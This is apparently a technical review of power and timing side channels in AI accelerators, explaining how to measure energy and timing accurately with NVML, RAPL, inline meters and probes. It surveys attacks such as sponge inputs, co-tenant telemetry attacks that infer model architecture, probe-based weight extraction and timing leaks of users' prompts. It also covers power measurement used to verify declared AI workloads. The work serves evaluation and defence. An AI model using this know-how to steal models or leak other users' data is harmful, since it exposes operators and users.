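# Measuring power and timing side channels of deep learning hardware under adversarial workloads

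## What power and timing measurements show about a chip at work

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information its designers did not mean to reveal. The power a neural network chip draws, the electromagnetic field around it and the time it takes to answer all vary with the model and the data, so each is a side channel. Cryptographers have used such effects since the 1990s to recover secret keys. Neural networks are a newer and more difficult target. A key is short and has a fixed length, while *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) points out that a network may hold billions of parameters whose leakage differs from layer to layer.

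Attackers and inspectors both measure a chip's power and timing, but for different reasons. An attacker wants to learn a secret or make a system waste energy, and may use an adversarial workload, which is an input or program chosen to increase resource use, expose a secret, disturb the hardware or mislead a measurement. Inspectors use the measurements to check what a machine is running without having to trust its owner.

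### Inside an accelerator

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to speed up neural networks. The most common is the graphics processor (GPU), and others include Google's TPU and the matrix units inside some CPUs. A GPU contains many copies of one processing block, the streaming multiprocessor. Each block has its own arithmetic units and a small, fast memory, and all the blocks share a larger cache and the main memory (DRAM). Most of the work is matrix multiplication. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *EnergAIzer* that matrix multiplications, reductions such as the softmax function, and simple element-by-element operations took up 90 to 99% of the running time of several language and vision models.

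Inference uses a finished model to turn an input into an output in one forward pass through the layers. Training repeats a longer cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide each training step into a forward pass, a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change, and an optimiser update that makes the changes. Memory speed probably limits the update more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip draws less power during it.

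Language models run inference in two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces output tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each one, so it spends most of this phase waiting on memory. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured both phases on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. With vLLM, an efficient serving program, one output token took about 750 to 850 times as much energy as one input token. With a simpler program, the ratio was only about 150 to 230 because prefill used much more energy. These tests ran one request at a time. A busy server processes many requests together and shares each read of the weights among them, so the gap should be smaller there.

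### Power, energy and latency

Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total it uses over a period, measured in joules. Latency is the time between a request and its result. The three are easy to confuse, and a measurement of one may not predict another well.

Ruf and Detyniecki's longest prompts were about 112,000 tokens. vLLM read such a prompt into Meta's Llama-3.1 8B model in 3.54 seconds and used 1,005 joules, while the simpler program took 25.54 seconds and used 7,600 joules. These figures work out to average draws of 284 and 298 watts, so the two runs would be hard to tell apart from power readings alone, even though their energy use differed by a factor of 7.6.

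Conversely, Lee and colleagues ran pairs of matrix multiplications that took about the same time but drew quite different power: 54 and 150 watts in one pair, 197 and 236 watts in another. In the first pair, the work filled the streaming multiprocessors unevenly. Latency depends on the slowest block, while power depends on how busy all the blocks are on average. In the second pair, one multiplication read more of its data from the cache, so it needed fewer DRAM accesses, which use more energy than cache reads.

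### The power equation

Switching a transistor between 0 and 1 moves a small charge, and moving charge takes energy. The more circuits switch in each clock cycle, the more power the chip draws. Engineers write this as a sum of static and dynamic power:

P = P_static + α × C × V² × f

Here α is the activity factor (the share of the circuitry that switches), C is the capacitance (the charge the circuits hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency. The device draws static power whenever it is on, because transistors let some current through even when they are not switching. Hardware engineers call this leakage, but in security work leakage means a statistical dependence of the readings on a secret. Lee and colleagues add a constant term for the other components on the board. Static and constant power together make up the idle draw, which is why a GPU at 10% utilisation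 does not consume 10% of its peak power, as *Energy Calculus* (2026) notes.

Multiplying power by run time t gives energy. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) wrote out this product and marked the four terms that someone who controls only the input can change. The input affects activity and run time directly, and temperature and frequency indirectly. The hardware determines capacitance, and the chip's power management sets the voltage.

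A chip's activity changes for several reasons. One is the values it processes. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) attributes the extra power of random matrix values to bit flips. Its GPU had 3,456 double-precision multiply-add units, each with 192 input bits that could change from one cycle to the next. Another reason is activation density, the share of a network's intermediate values that are not zero. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some accelerators save work by skipping the zeros, so an input that leaves fewer zeros reduces the savings. These savings can be large, since by the figures Shumailov and colleagues used for an older chip technology, fetching one 32-bit value from DRAM takes about 500 times as much energy as one multiplication. But this effect exists only where the hardware or software skips zeros, and Gu,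 Gao and colleagues (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that ordinary dense GPU routines generally do not.

Run time depends on how many operations the input triggers, which for a language model depends mostly on the length of the answer. Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "sponge example" for an input designed to maximise a network's energy use or run time. Their sponge examples for translation models worked largely by lengthening the token sequences.

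Static power rises with temperature because hot transistors leak more current. A workload that heats the chip therefore also raises the baseline for later power readings.

A chip throttles, or automatically lowers its clock frequency, to stay within a power or temperature limit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that very large matrix multiplications pushed NVIDIA's B300 GPU against its power limit. The median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell with it, from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second. A limit has no effect until the workload reaches it, as *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) explains. A power cap can raise or lower the energy used per token. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a 300-watt cap on Blackwell GPUs cut the speed of a single reasoning request by a factor of 3.1 and raised energy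 per token to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. With four requests arriving each second, the same cap gave the lowest energy per token of all the settings.

Throttling and related clock control also turn differences in power into differences in timing. Wang, Fletcher and Kohlbrenner showed this on Intel and AMD processors with an attack known as Hertzbleed. The data changed the power draw, which changed the clock frequency and therefore how long a computation took. A remote attacker could observe that time without a power reading, so a system may still leak power information through its response times even if its owner has blocked access to every power sensor.

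### Two directions of dependence

Inputs change a chip's power use and run time, and measurements of these reveal inputs, models or workloads. Gu and colleagues treat the changes as a threat to availability and the leaks as a threat to confidentiality, and keep the two apart even though both rest on the same variable run time. Both threats can affect the same component. Many object detectors end with a step that discards overlapping candidate boxes, and it runs longer the more candidates it receives. An attacker can flood it with false candidates to cause delay, or time it to learn something about what the detector found.

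Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, ran vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on a laptop with its GPU clock locked. For the smallest model, InternVL3-1B, they fitted a run time of 0.28 milliseconds per input token and 3.14 milliseconds per output token, plus 178 milliseconds of fixed overhead. The whole laptop drew 52.4 watts on average.

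Take the direction from input to cost. A request with 300 input tokens that asks for a one-word answer, say 3 output tokens, takes 84 + 9 + 178 = 271 milliseconds, or about 14 joules. Ask for a full description instead and let the answer run to 400 tokens. The time becomes 84 + 1,256 + 178 = 1,518 milliseconds and the energy about 80 joules. A few changed words in the prompt have multiplied the energy by more than five, and average power has not moved. (Zhan and colleagues tested this last point on a second device, a Jetson Orin NX, where prompts that drew 3 and 398 output tokens gave 14.8 and 14.6 watts.)

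The same formula lets an observer who knows the model and the input length work out the length of a reply from its timing, without reading it. If the reply takes 890 milliseconds, the observer subtracts the 262 that do not depend on the answer and divides the remaining 628 by 3.14 to get a length of 200. Average power on the laptop reveals which model is running. InternVL3-1B drew 52.4 watts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B 76.8 and Gemma-3-4B 90.5, each with a spread of about 3 watts or less.

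Zhan and colleagues call average power a model's "fingerprint", which seems too strong. On the Jetson in its 15-watt mode, InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B drew 14.6 and 14.1 watts, which would be hard to tell apart. The finding that power stays constant also should not be extended to data-centre GPUs, where prefill typically draws more than decode. An identification holds only for the device, settings and list of candidate models on which it was tested.

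### Four positions of an observer

What an observer can learn depends heavily on where they stand.

A remote user can cause waste just by sending requests and timing the answers. Shumailov and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its model. They kept the inputs that took longest, generated new ones from them, and raised the response time for 50 characters of text from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. They could not measure energy use, but inferred that it rose too. The other plausible goal is to learn private information. Services often keep the intermediate results of earlier prompts, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes how a prompt whose beginning matches a stored one gets a faster first token, so the sender learns that someone has used that beginning before. The main obstacle is other people's traffic. *Queuing for Secrets* (2026)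 argues that attackers who compare raw response times can draw wrong conclusions when server load shifts, and it models the load explicitly. Someone who taps the network sees a little more than a user does. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the reply.

A co-tenant, meaning another customer or program on the same physical machine, may be able to read a chip's telemetry, the readings it reports about itself through software. In *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), the victim and the attacker rent separate virtual slices of one NVIDIA GPU, and the attacker runs nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which needs no administrator rights. The power and temperature readings come from sensors on the physical chip, so they also reflect the victim's work. About seven readings a second were enough to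 target a model's architecture, such as its number of layers, and the natural goal of such an attack is to steal the design. NVIDIA responded that operators should switch telemetry off in security-sensitive uses, but some attacks don't need telemetry. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attacker on a different GPU in the same server who only times their own program. When the victim is a language model that keeps part of its data in the host's memory, the attacker can use those timings to work out how long each answer was and to help infer whether the model refused the request.

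The third position needs physical access, because someone must hold a probe near the device or attach one to its power lines. The probe records a trace, a series of readings taken while a workload runs, in much finer detail than telemetry offers. Traces can reveal the model's weights and private inputs, though collecting them can be slow. In the BarraCUDA attack, which Mohammadi and colleagues describe in their survey, the attackers placed an electromagnetic probe close to the GPU core of a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer, and recorded about 15 million traces over ten days to extract weights and biases. They also knew the architecture beforehand and chose the inputs. These conditions are easier to meet with a camera or drone that the attacker can take home than with a server in a guarded building.

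An inspector measures a machine that someone else operates, and the operator may have something to hide. Telemetry is weak evidence here because it passes through software the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that the operator could forge it or replay an old recording. They instead clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. The probe registers changes in current but not its steady level, so it shows the timing of the work but not the total power drawn. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats access to individual GPUs as unrealistic for most agreements and uses a meter for the whole facility. Both studies aim to verify how machines are used, for instance that a machine declared for inference is not training a model.

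### What an evaluator has to fix first

Before taking any reading, an evaluator needs to settle four things: the target, the secret or cost in question, the observer, and the baseline.

Besides the chip, the target includes the model, the serving software, the number of simultaneous requests and the power limit, since each of these changed results severalfold or reversed them in the measurements above. The secret or cost has to be one named quantity. "Resource use" is too vague because joules and seconds can diverge, and "information about the model" could mean its family, layer count or weights, which differ enormously in value and in how hard they are to recover. The evaluator also has to state the observer's position, what the observer knows in advance, whether they can choose the inputs, and how many readings they can collect before being noticed.

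The hardest part of these measurements is choosing a baseline. Plain power readings are usually compared with the idle draw, which *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) averages over ten seconds before each task. For attacks that raise the cost of running a model, Gu and colleagues recommend a baseline of ordinary inputs matched on model, hardware, batch size and load. They warn against also matching on the quantity under attack, because comparing a prompt that forces long answers only with other prompts that got long answers hides the attack's effect. They also warn that a ratio can be huge because its denominator is tiny, as with the Azure attack. Its 6,000-fold slowdown assumes a normal response time of 1 millisecond, but the fastest translation models that Shumailov and colleagues ran on their own GPU took about 50 milliseconds for ordinary text. Relative to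 that figure, the slowdown would be 120-fold, which is still serious for the service's operator.

The baseline for an attack on a secret is what the observer could have guessed without the trace or learned from a cruder signal. The study of the cross-GPU timing channel shows that the timings reveal the length of an answer, and is careful not to claim that they do so better than a simple indicator of whether the neighbouring GPU is busy.

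## Choosing an instrument to measure power and energy

The choice of instrument can change a result as much as the workload does. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) ran the same short program repeatedly on an A100, and nvidia-smi gave readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts because the GPU's sensor measured only parts of each run.

Most errors of this kind come from a sensor's update period, which is the time between new values, and its averaging window, which is the stretch of time each value covers. Software that reads a slow sensor a thousand times a second gets the same value many times over. If the window is shorter than the update period, the readings miss part of the run.

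### NVML power readings

NVML is NVIDIA's software interface to the power, energy and temperature readings of its GPUs, and nvidia-smi gets its data from NVML. Neither normally needs administrator rights. On most cards, current passes through a small resistor on the circuit board, and a monitoring chip calculates the current from the voltage across the resistor. Some old or cheap cards only estimate power from circuit activity. The reading covers the whole board, including the GPU's memory, but nothing else in the server.

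When Yang and colleagues began their study, NVIDIA's documentation listed an accuracy of ±5 watts and few other details. They tested more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models, covering all 12 generations that support power management. For the 20 cards they had physical access to, they also connected a commercial meter between the power supply and the card and logged voltage and current 5,000 times a second.

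The test program switches a GPU between high and low power in a square wave. A long chain of multiply-add operations produces the high state, and a timed sleep produces the low state. The length of the chain sets how long the high state lasts, and the number of active streaming multiprocessors sets how much power the GPU draws in that state. Since the shape of the load is known, any distortion in the readings must come from the sensor.

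The first experiment switched the load every few milliseconds and measured how long each reading stayed the same. Each reading lasted 20 milliseconds on a V100 and about 100 milliseconds on an A100.

The second test turned the load on once, for six seconds. On some cards the reading jumped at the next update. On others it climbed steadily for a full second, as a one-second running average would. Under steady loads, each card's readings were almost perfectly linear against the meter's, but the slope was usually wrong by up to 5%. The error is therefore a percentage rather than a fixed 5 watts, and it can reach 35 watts on a 700-watt H100. NVIDIA's documentation now gives ±5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026). The error varied from card to card with no pattern by model or manufacturer. An evaluator can trust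 NVML to rank two workloads on one card, but a difference of a few per cent between two cards may come entirely from their resistors.

In the third experiment, Yang and colleagues looked for the averaging window by setting the period of the square wave to match the update period. A sensor that averages over the whole period should give a flat line halfway between high and low, and the RTX 3090's did. The A100's readings swung up and down, so its window had to be shorter. To find the length, they simulated the readings that different windows would produce and chose the window whose readings best matched the shape of the measured ones, repeating this 32 times at each of six wave periods. The A100's sensor averages over 25 milliseconds out of every 100 and misses the other three-quarters of the run.

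With drivers released after March 2023, which offer "instant" and "average" readings, the results for common GPUs were as follows.

| GPU and reading | Update period | Averaging window |
|---|---|---|
| V100, P100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| RTX 3090, instant | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, instant | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
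| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms |

The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Its "instant" power reading rises when only the CPU is busy, so it seems to cover the whole package and not just the GPU.

Yang and colleagues then measured the energy of nine real workloads, including image classification and language processing. Running each one once and taking the readings at face value gave an average error of 39% against the meter, and up to about 70% in the worst cases. They got this down to about 5% with a more careful procedure:

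1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds. If the sensor has gaps, insert eight short delays so that different parts of the program fall inside the window.
2. Repeat the whole set four times, with a random pause before each.
3. Discard the readings from the period when the sensor was still rising, and shift the rest back in time to allow for the averaging.

The delays matter most on cards like the A100. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, they cut the standard deviation of the error across trials from as much as 30% to under 5%. Most of the remaining error was the card's own slope error, which a one-off calibration against a meter can remove.

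This procedure works only for someone who can repeat the program at will. A co-tenant who watches another customer's workload through nvidia-smi cannot repeat it, and polling faster will not fill the gaps.

Despite these problems, NVML is often the only practical option on a large cluster, where fitting a meter to every card would be too much work. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses NVML as the reference signal after checking it against whole-machine power for two devices. That seems reasonable for long training runs with steady power, but much less reasonable for bursts of a few milliseconds.

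### NVML energy counters

NVML also has a counter that records, in millijoules, the energy a GPU has used since its driver last loaded. The evaluator reads it before and after a task and subtracts to get the energy used in between. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter as its main measure because one-second power averages blur short decode phases and the pauses between GPU tasks.

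The counter has an update period too. In *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels*, Patrou, Prokopenko and colleagues (2026) timed 100 updates on two H100s and found a median interval of almost exactly 100 milliseconds. They measured only code regions that lasted at least 101 milliseconds and discarded any result where the counter had not changed. Their measuring code added 6.31 milliseconds per region, about 6% of the shortest region they allowed.

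A minimum task length of 101 milliseconds guarantees an update but not an accurate result. Each reading can be up to 100 milliseconds old, so the difference between the readings before and after a task may include energy used before it began and miss some used at its end. For a GPU that draws 75 watts when idle and 400 watts when working, the error can reach 0.1 × (400 − 75) = 32.5 joules. That is 80% of the energy of a 101-millisecond task, 8% for a one-second task and 0.8% for a ten-second task. Ten seconds is a better target for keeping the error from this source to about 1%.

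It is less clear whether the counter has the same measurement gaps as the sensor on the A100 and H100. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, calls the counter exact because the hardware adds up the energy. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) assumes that the gaps affect the counter too, and warns readers about them. Yang and colleagues tested power readings but not the counter, so their results don't show which view is correct. Anyone who needs absolute joules from these cards should check the counter against an external meter at least once.

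Availability also varies. NVIDIA lists the counter for Volta and newer GPUs, but Fischetti could not find it on A40 and RTX 3090 cards. On a Blackwell server card, nvidia-smi's list of fields suggested that the counter was missing, but a direct NVML query found it. Fischetti's software records the source of every energy figure and rejects readings of zero, because a broken counter would otherwise look like a large energy saving.

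### Programs shorter than the averaging window

A GPU runs its work as a sequence of kernels, small programs that the CPU launches one after another. A kernel might multiply two matrices and finish in well under a millisecond. *FinGraV* (Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim, 2024) studied such kernels on AMD's MI300X, using an internal AMD logger that gives the average power over the last millisecond. This is far faster than NVML, but many kernels take less than a millisecond to run.

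When the GPU starts from idle, the first readings average the kernel's power with the idle power before it. The running time settles after about three executions, when most people would take their measurement, but the power reading is still climbing because the averaging window includes some of the earlier, lower-power period. Measuring too early gave an error of up to 80% when multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, and about 20% for 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, whose multiplication takes longer than the window.

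FinGraV measures kernels shorter than the power logger's 1-millisecond window by running them back to back until they fill it, so a 100-microsecond kernel needs ten executions. Each run starts after a random delay, so the power reading falls at a different point in the kernel. Because the logger does not record when a kernel starts, the method matches the GPU's clock to the CPU's. It discards runs whose duration differs from the most common one by more than 2 to 5%, and combines the remaining readings, usually from about 200 runs, into one curve. Fifty runs were enough to show the curve's general shape.

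The window also mixes power from neighbouring kernels. The small matrix multiplication appeared to draw much less power than normal after a series of memory-bound kernels, and more after larger multiplications. In a security test, a classifier that seems to recognise a short operation from its power may instead be recognising what ran before it.

People without AMD's internal logger can instead repeat an operation long enough for an ordinary sensor to measure it. *Magneton* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) records the inputs of each operator (a basic step such as a convolution) and replays the operator until the sensor's reading settles. This gives a good average for the operator but hides any variation within it. It also requires control of the program, so it suits an evaluator better than an attacker or an inspector.

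### Power shared between partitions

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into isolated partitions for different users. The hardware tracks how busy each partition is, but reports power only for the whole card. This shared power reading allowed the Energon attack to detect another user's activity. Operators also have serious difficulty measuring how much energy each customer used without a power reading for each partition.

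*On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025) tries to attribute an A100's power draw to its partitions. The card draws about 85 watts when idle, which no single partition causes. The paper divides this idle power in proportion to partition size, so if partitions of two and three slices are in use, the first gets 34 watts and the second 51. This convention is sensible, but a different one would fit the readings equally well.

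Active power is harder to divide between workloads because it is not additive. When Vamja and colleagues ran 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic at the same time, the GPU drew much less power than expected from measuring each separately. There is no obvious way to divide the difference between the two workloads.

They therefore trained models to predict each partition's power from its utilisation. With two language models running side by side, the predictions added up to about 40% more than the measured total. Scaling fixes the total:

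scaled power of partition k = (predicted power of k ÷ sum of all predictions) × measured active power

If the models predict 90 and 150 watts of active power for two partitions and the card is using 160, scaling gives the partitions 60 and 100. The sum then matches the card's total, but nobody can check the split directly because no sensor measures a single partition. Vamja and colleagues tested it indirectly by checking whether one partition's share stayed the same when only its neighbour's load changed. Models trained on whole-GPU data did poorly, raising the first partition's share when its neighbour started work. Models fitted during the run to each partition's own utilisation were much more stable.

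Stability makes the split more plausible but does not prove it correct. These estimates are a poor basis for leakage tests, because a partition can be equally busy on two inputs and still draw different power. The safest way to measure one partition is to leave the others empty.

### RAPL and server management sensors

GPU readings leave out much of a server's power consumption. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, a server with two Blackwell GPUs drew 1,406 watts on average while running a coding agent. The GPUs used 785 watts, the CPUs 333 and the memory 14. The other 274 went to fans, power conversion and smaller components. Across all the workloads, GPU readings left out 41 to 45% of the server's energy use.

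RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), the set of energy counters built into Intel and many AMD processors, is the standard source for CPU measurements. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) describes Intel's version, which updates about once a millisecond and has separate counters for the processor package, the cores, the integrated graphics and the memory. Software reads the counters from processor registers or Linux files, usually with administrator rights.

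RAPL's accuracy depends on the processor. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) explains that Intel's first version, from 2011, estimated energy from activity. Since the Haswell generation, Intel's counters have used real measurements from the voltage regulators. AMD's early Zen processors used a model similar to Intel's first one, which can give inconsistent results. RAPL does not cover disks or network hardware, and it cannot separate the energy use of programs that share a processor. Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026), in *The Energy Blind Spot*, cite errors of 10 to 23 times when people use RAPL to attribute energy on multi-tenant machines.

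Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that reads power sensors around the machine. Administrators query it through a standard interface called IPMI. The controller reports total power as well as the power used by fans and other parts, but it is slow. *Where Does the Energy Go?* took one reading a second. In that study, IPMI and RAPL agreed on CPU power to within 0.1 to 0.6%. This is reassuring, but the two could share an error, and the study had no external meter on the mains side to rule this out.

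Whole-server readings are also easy to misuse. On a shared server, Fischetti found that IPMI overstated the energy of one job by a factor of about 11, and subtracting idle power did not help while other people's jobs were running. On a server reserved for a single job, IPMI reported 210.9 kJ, while the GPU's own power readings, obtained through NVML, gave 54.5 kJ. Seven idle GPUs, the CPU and the fans accounted for the difference. Comparing increases over idle power was more useful. Server power rose by 349 watts and GPU power by 270 watts, so the job caused roughly 80 watts of consumption that NVML did not measure.

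Newer hardware doesn't always provide more power data. Panigrahy and Tyagi examined the ASUS Ascent GX10, a desktop AI computer built around NVIDIA's GB10 chip. They tried seven interfaces and found only the GPU's instantaneous power, available through NVML, with no readings for the CPU or memory. The chip's firmware calculates these missing figures, and a driver written by outside developers can read them on a similar Acer machine, but NVIDIA has said it has no plans to expose the CPU data. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a less powerful device, gives separate readings for its CPU, GPU and memory. For the GX10, Panigrahy and Tyagi suggest metering the power input and subtracting the GPU's reading. The result combines the CPU's power with that of all the other components, and it includes the errors of both instruments.

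### Inline meters

An inline meter sits in the supply line and measures voltage and current together, so it gives true power. A GPU card has several supply lines. Up to 75 watts, including 10 at 3.3 volts, come through the motherboard slot. The rest of the card's power comes through 12-volt cables. A meter on the cables alone misses the power drawn through the slot. Even the meter that Yang and colleagues used left out the 3.3-volt line.

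van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, present an open design that covers all of these lines and costs less than €100 in parts. It takes up to 20,000 readings a second. To reach the slot power, they fit a modified riser card, an adapter between the motherboard and the GPU. The worst-case error is 5 watts for the cable module, 4.2 for the 12-volt slot line and 1.2 for the 3.3-volt line. In the unlikely case that all three errors point the same way, the total is about 10 watts. This hardly matters for a GPU drawing 400 watts, but it does for a small card drawing 40.

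Readings are noisier at higher sampling rates. The 12-volt, 10-amp module's readings had a standard deviation of 0.72 watts at 20,000 per second and 0.16 watts when averaged down to 1,000 per second. Their average moved by no more than 0.09 watts over 50 hours of testing.

On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, PowerSensor3 picked up brief dips in power between batches of work. NVML's instant reading followed the overall curve fairly well but missed the dips, and its one-second average was useless for a two-second kernel. The built-in sensor on an AMD W7700, however, closely matched PowerSensor3, so results from one vendor's sensor do not carry over to another's.

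A fast meter also saves time. Van der Vlugt and colleagues used one to test 5,120 configurations of a program in 2,274 seconds and find the most efficient. They estimate that the built-in sensor would have taken 7,394 seconds, because each configuration would have had to run for much longer. The main drawback is that someone has to open the machine and rewire its power supply, which is fine on an evaluator's own bench but rarely possible in a rented data centre.

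### Current and electromagnetic probes

A current probe clamps around an existing cable, so nobody has to cut the supply. One of the two common types, the Hall-effect sensor, responds to the magnetic field around the current, including a constant field. It can sometimes be used from outside the machine. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes using one to measure current at a computer's USB or HDMI port. The GPU's power consumption affects that current, and the measurements were enough to identify the family of neural network that was running.

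A Rogowski probe is a coil of wire around the cable. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil:

v = M × dI/dt

Here M is a constant of the coil and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes. The probe's electronics add up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. A constant current produces no signal, whether it is 1 amp or 50, because dI/dt is zero. Engineers call such a probe AC-coupled.

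The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used on an H200 responds to changes between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same probe model, which outputs 50 millivolts per amp. If the GPU's draw through a 12-volt cable rises from 200 to 400 watts and stays there, the current goes from 16.7 to 33.3 amps and the probe's output jumps by about 0.83 volts. Because of the 34-hertz lower limit, most of this jump fades within about 10 milliseconds. Once it has faded completely, the output at 400 watts is the same as it was at 200.

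Such a probe therefore cannot measure average power, total energy or idle draw. It measures changes in current, not power. Power also depends on voltage, which can sag under load and which neither study recorded. Both studies clamped the probe around the auxiliary supply cables, so it did not pick up current from the slot.

An inspector may accept these losses, since the operator's software cannot forge the probe's output. But the sampling rate needs some care. In a trial at 100 million samples a second, Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the signal below 1 megahertz and chose 10 million samples a second for their main recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used only about 200,000 samples a second, without first filtering out faster signals. At that rate, anything above 100 kilohertz shows up at a false, lower frequency, so a 250-kilohertz signal would appear at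 about 50 kilohertz. Such a pattern may still be useful to a classifier, but the classifier might fail on recordings made at a different rate.

Electromagnetic probes pick up the field near the device. Their output depends on the probe's position and angle, so it has no fixed relation to power in watts. Cheap probes can still be effective. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a $3 magnetic sensor that took 47,000 readings a second. A slower sensor would have had trouble with short events such as small matrix multiplications. Other power side-channel attacks have sampled 400,000 to 2.5 billion times a second, which captures more detail but produces far more data to process.

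### Which instrument for which question

A more accurate instrument is not always the right one. To find out what a co-tenant could learn, an evaluator should use the readings a co-tenant can get, including their gaps. Using an instrument that is not accurate enough is the more dangerous mistake, because a probe next to the chip may find a leak that nvidia-smi does not show.

| Question | Instrument | Main caution |
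|---|---|---|
| How much power does a steady GPU workload draw? | NVML power readings | Error of about 5%; compare workloads on the same card |
| How much GPU energy does a task of ten seconds or more use? | NVML energy counter | Check it once against an inline meter |
| How much energy does a very short kernel use? | Inline meter, or NVML with the kernel repeated | Repetition gives only an average |
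| How does power change from one millisecond to the next? | Inline meter | Include the slot as well as the cables |
| How much energy does the CPU use? | RAPL | Covers all programs on the processor; older versions are estimates |
| What does a workload cost the whole server? | IPMI or a meter at the wall | Reserve the server and measure its idle power |
| How much energy does one GPU partition use? | NVML, with the other partitions empty | On a busy GPU, any split is an estimate |
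| What could a co-tenant learn? | The telemetry open to that co-tenant | Says nothing about attackers with better access |
| What kind of work is an untrusted machine doing? | Current probe | A Rogowski probe gives no watts or joules |
| Does a chip leak secrets to someone beside it? | Electromagnetic probe or fast current probe | Results depend on position and sampling rate |

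## Planning a measurement and testing whether a difference is real

Two workloads can give different readings for reasons unrelated to the workloads. One may have run on a hotter chip, at a lower clock frequency or just after a heavier job. An evaluator first has to remove as many of these differences in conditions as possible, and then judge whether the remaining difference in readings is larger than chance would produce.

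### A measurement protocol

These steps suit energy comparisons and, with small changes, the collection of traces for a leakage test.

1. Fix the GPU's clock frequency, or record it throughout. Otherwise a change of clock can look like a difference between workloads, and the run times of a single workload may fall into separate clusters. Leave the clock free if its response to data is the thing under test, as in Hertzbleed.
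2. Warm up before recording. Early runs include one-off costs such as memory allocation, so their times are too long, while a cold chip draws too little power.
3. Start every run at the same temperature. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Engineering* (2026) points out that a hotter GPU uses more energy for the same computation. If the temperature drifts, energy creeps up from run to run although the work has not changed.
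4. Synchronise the GPU before each reading. The CPU launches kernels and moves on without waiting for them, so an unsynchronised timer can stop while the GPU is still working. The giveaway is a measured time that barely grows when the program does more work.
5. Repeat short kernels until they fill a long window. If the window is too short, many readings are zero and the rest are far too large.
6. Randomise the order of the conditions. If A always runs before B, any slow drift in the machine becomes a difference between A and B, and it changes sign when the order is reversed.
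7. Measure idle power in the same session, and decide whether to subtract it. Without an idle figure, nobody can tell how much of an energy saving came from less activity and how much from a shorter run.
8. Cool down between runs. Otherwise each workload inherits heat from the one before, and its energy depends on its neighbour in the schedule.
9. Repeat the comparison on a second device. A result from one card may come from a quirk of that card, in which case its size or direction will change on the next one.

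Locking the clock only sets a target, because a chip near its power limit will still throttle. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) reports an example from a search for energy-efficient ways to train language models on A100s. With the clock set to 1,410 MHz, one schedule kept the chip so busy that it throttled to an average of about 1,350 MHz, while its power stayed close to the 1,410 MHz level. A different schedule at a steady 1,350 MHz was faster and used 10.7% less energy. That result would be hard to explain from a record of the clock setting alone.

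Synchronisation can involve the CPU as well as the GPU. Zeus, an open-source energy measurement library, originally had an option to synchronise GPU work at the start and end of each measurement window. Its developers later extended the option to CPU work because the machine learning framework JAX also runs CPU code in the background, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Zeus*.

A good check on the whole procedure is to measure one workload as if it were two different conditions. Any clear difference between the two sets of results comes from an error in the procedure.

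### Choosing the window and the cooldown

Wu and colleagues tested their own settings, which few studies do. They ran one repeating piece of a Llama 3.2 3B training step on eight A100s and measured its energy use ten times at each setting.

In the first test, the cooldown stayed at 5 seconds while the measurement window varied from 1 to 10 seconds. Windows under 2 seconds gave widely scattered results because NVML's energy counter updates only about every 100 milliseconds. Their average was too low because the GPU had not fully warmed up. Readings were stable with windows of 5 seconds or longer.

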